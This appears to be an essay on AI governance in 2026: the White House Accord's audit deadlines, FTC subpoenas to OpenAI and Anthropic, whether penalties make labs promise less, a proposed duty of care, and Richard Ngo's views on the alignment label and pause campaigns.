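An outside auditor can look for broken promises without waiting for an employee to risk her job. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general). They agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and board supervision. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

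The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company then agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

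The companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards in place. An auditor could help improve a draft, so this order may not matter much. However, a lab that sets itself an easy standard could still pass its audit without being careful, whereas a financial auditor applies rules that the company didn't write. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, and the commitments are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

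Still, the Accord goes further than what most signatories had before. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports and OpenAI has admitted outside assessors, but each company chose its own arrangement. People will be able to compare the six companies' audits for the first time if all six publish the findings, but the companies have not said that they will.

### Holding companies to their own words

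Consumer law comes closest to giving internal critique legal force. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. A company generally doesn't have to advertise its product as safe. But if it chooses to, and the claim misleads customers about something that matters to them, the FTC can act without first deciding how safe AI should be.

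On 14 October 2026, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency wanted documents about incidents and safeguards, as well as the companies' marketing materials. With these, it could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* confirmed that the agency was looking for possible consumer protection violations in an investigation that began that summer. Also on 14 October, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about how safe its chatbot was.

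The FTC has not accused either company of deceiving anyone. If it does, it will probably find it easier to challenge a specific claim about a product than a professed ideal such as benefiting humanity, which no customer could test. Consumer law also mainly protects customers, whereas a catastrophe would harm people who had never used a chatbot or read an advertisement for one.

Officials can also choose whom to investigate. Anthropic, which has publicly clashed with the Trump administration, warned investors before its share sale that it would probably continue to face disproportionate scrutiny. The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on the day the company began pitching the shares. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, thought this appeared to confirm the warning. The FTC said that people at other AI companies had received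 similar demands, but named none. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that agreed on the Accord's deadlines. A lab may conclude that staying on good terms with the administration matters more than keeping its promises to the public.

### Would companies promise less?

If breaking a promise brings lawsuits and bad publicity, a company's lawyers may advise it to make fewer promises. Critics may already encourage this by paying more attention to Anthropic, which published detailed rules, than to companies that never published any. Labs could end up avoiding inconsistency by making no commitments at all.

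How likely this is depends on what promises are worth to a company. Suppose a promise to run certain tests before every launch would bring a lab $10 million in customers and recruits, but the lab would pay a $50 million penalty if it broke the promise. A lab with a 90 per cent chance of keeping its word faces an expected penalty of $5 million, so it should make the promise. A lab with a 50 per cent chance faces an expected penalty of $25 million, so it should not. The penalty is useful here because it lets customers and recruits tell the two labs apart. But if the penalty were $150 million, even the more reliable lab would face an expected penalty of $15 million and would not make the promise.

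So penalties can be too high, and they should be lower for a company that changes a promise openly and with enough notice than for one that breaks it in secret. The example also assumes that people reward specific promises. If a vague statement about caution attracts just as many recruits, a lab has no reason to risk a more specific promise.

A more reliable answer is to impose some duties on companies regardless of what they have promised. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, which generally means a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming others. A company couldn't escape this duty by promising less. But courts would have to decide what counts as reasonable care in an industry whose own researchers say they have no reliable way to align AI. The draft would also override state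 AI laws, which might include California's requirement that labs follow their own frameworks.

| Safeguard | Standard | Effect if a lab promises less |
|---|---|---|
| Ngo's norm | The beliefs its leaders have stated | Critics have less to check |
| Federal whistleblower bill | Substantial and specific danger to the public | Very little |
| Audits under the Accord | The company's internal standards | The audit may be easier to pass |
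| Law against deceptive claims | What the company tells customers | There are fewer claims to challenge |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care | Very little |

### Giving up the banner, or the race

Some people think the gap between ideals and conduct is too wide for any of these measures to close. Ngo has given up on "alignment research" as a rallying cry, and he thinks "AI safety" is even worse because it now mainly describes a social group. He still believes the alignment problem is real and extremely important, and that most progress on it comes from people close to the field. But he no longer wants to promote the field as a whole or defer to its consensus, and he argues that the alignment community has lost any moral right to seek power on altruistic grounds.

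Without the label, funders would have to ask what a project will find out and whether the people running it are trustworthy, which would make safetywashing harder. But ambitious people could take over Ngo's preferred "high-integrity scientific research" in the same way, and integrity is at least as hard to measure as safety. Dropping the label could also be another way to lower the ideal. When a lab says it works on alignment, critics can ask whether it does, but they could no longer ask that if the lab called everything research.

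Other people want to change the conduct completely by stopping frontier development. A lab's professed caution might lead it to stop if it believed it couldn't make its next model safe, but its rivals would be free to continue. Campaigners therefore look to governments. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the launch of Team Human, a public movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Such an agreement wouldn't stop development, but it would bind companies that had never promised to be careful.

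Ngo admires the pause campaigners' courage and is more excited about them than about the rest of the alignment community. But he worries that they can't reliably tell which of their strategies might help someone gain dictatorial power. To enforce a worldwide halt, governments would probably have to inspect data centres and control who gets advanced chips, and a government with those powers could secretly exempt itself from the halt. Campaigners who share OpenAI's professed aim of not concentrating power would have to say who would inspect the governments enforcing it.
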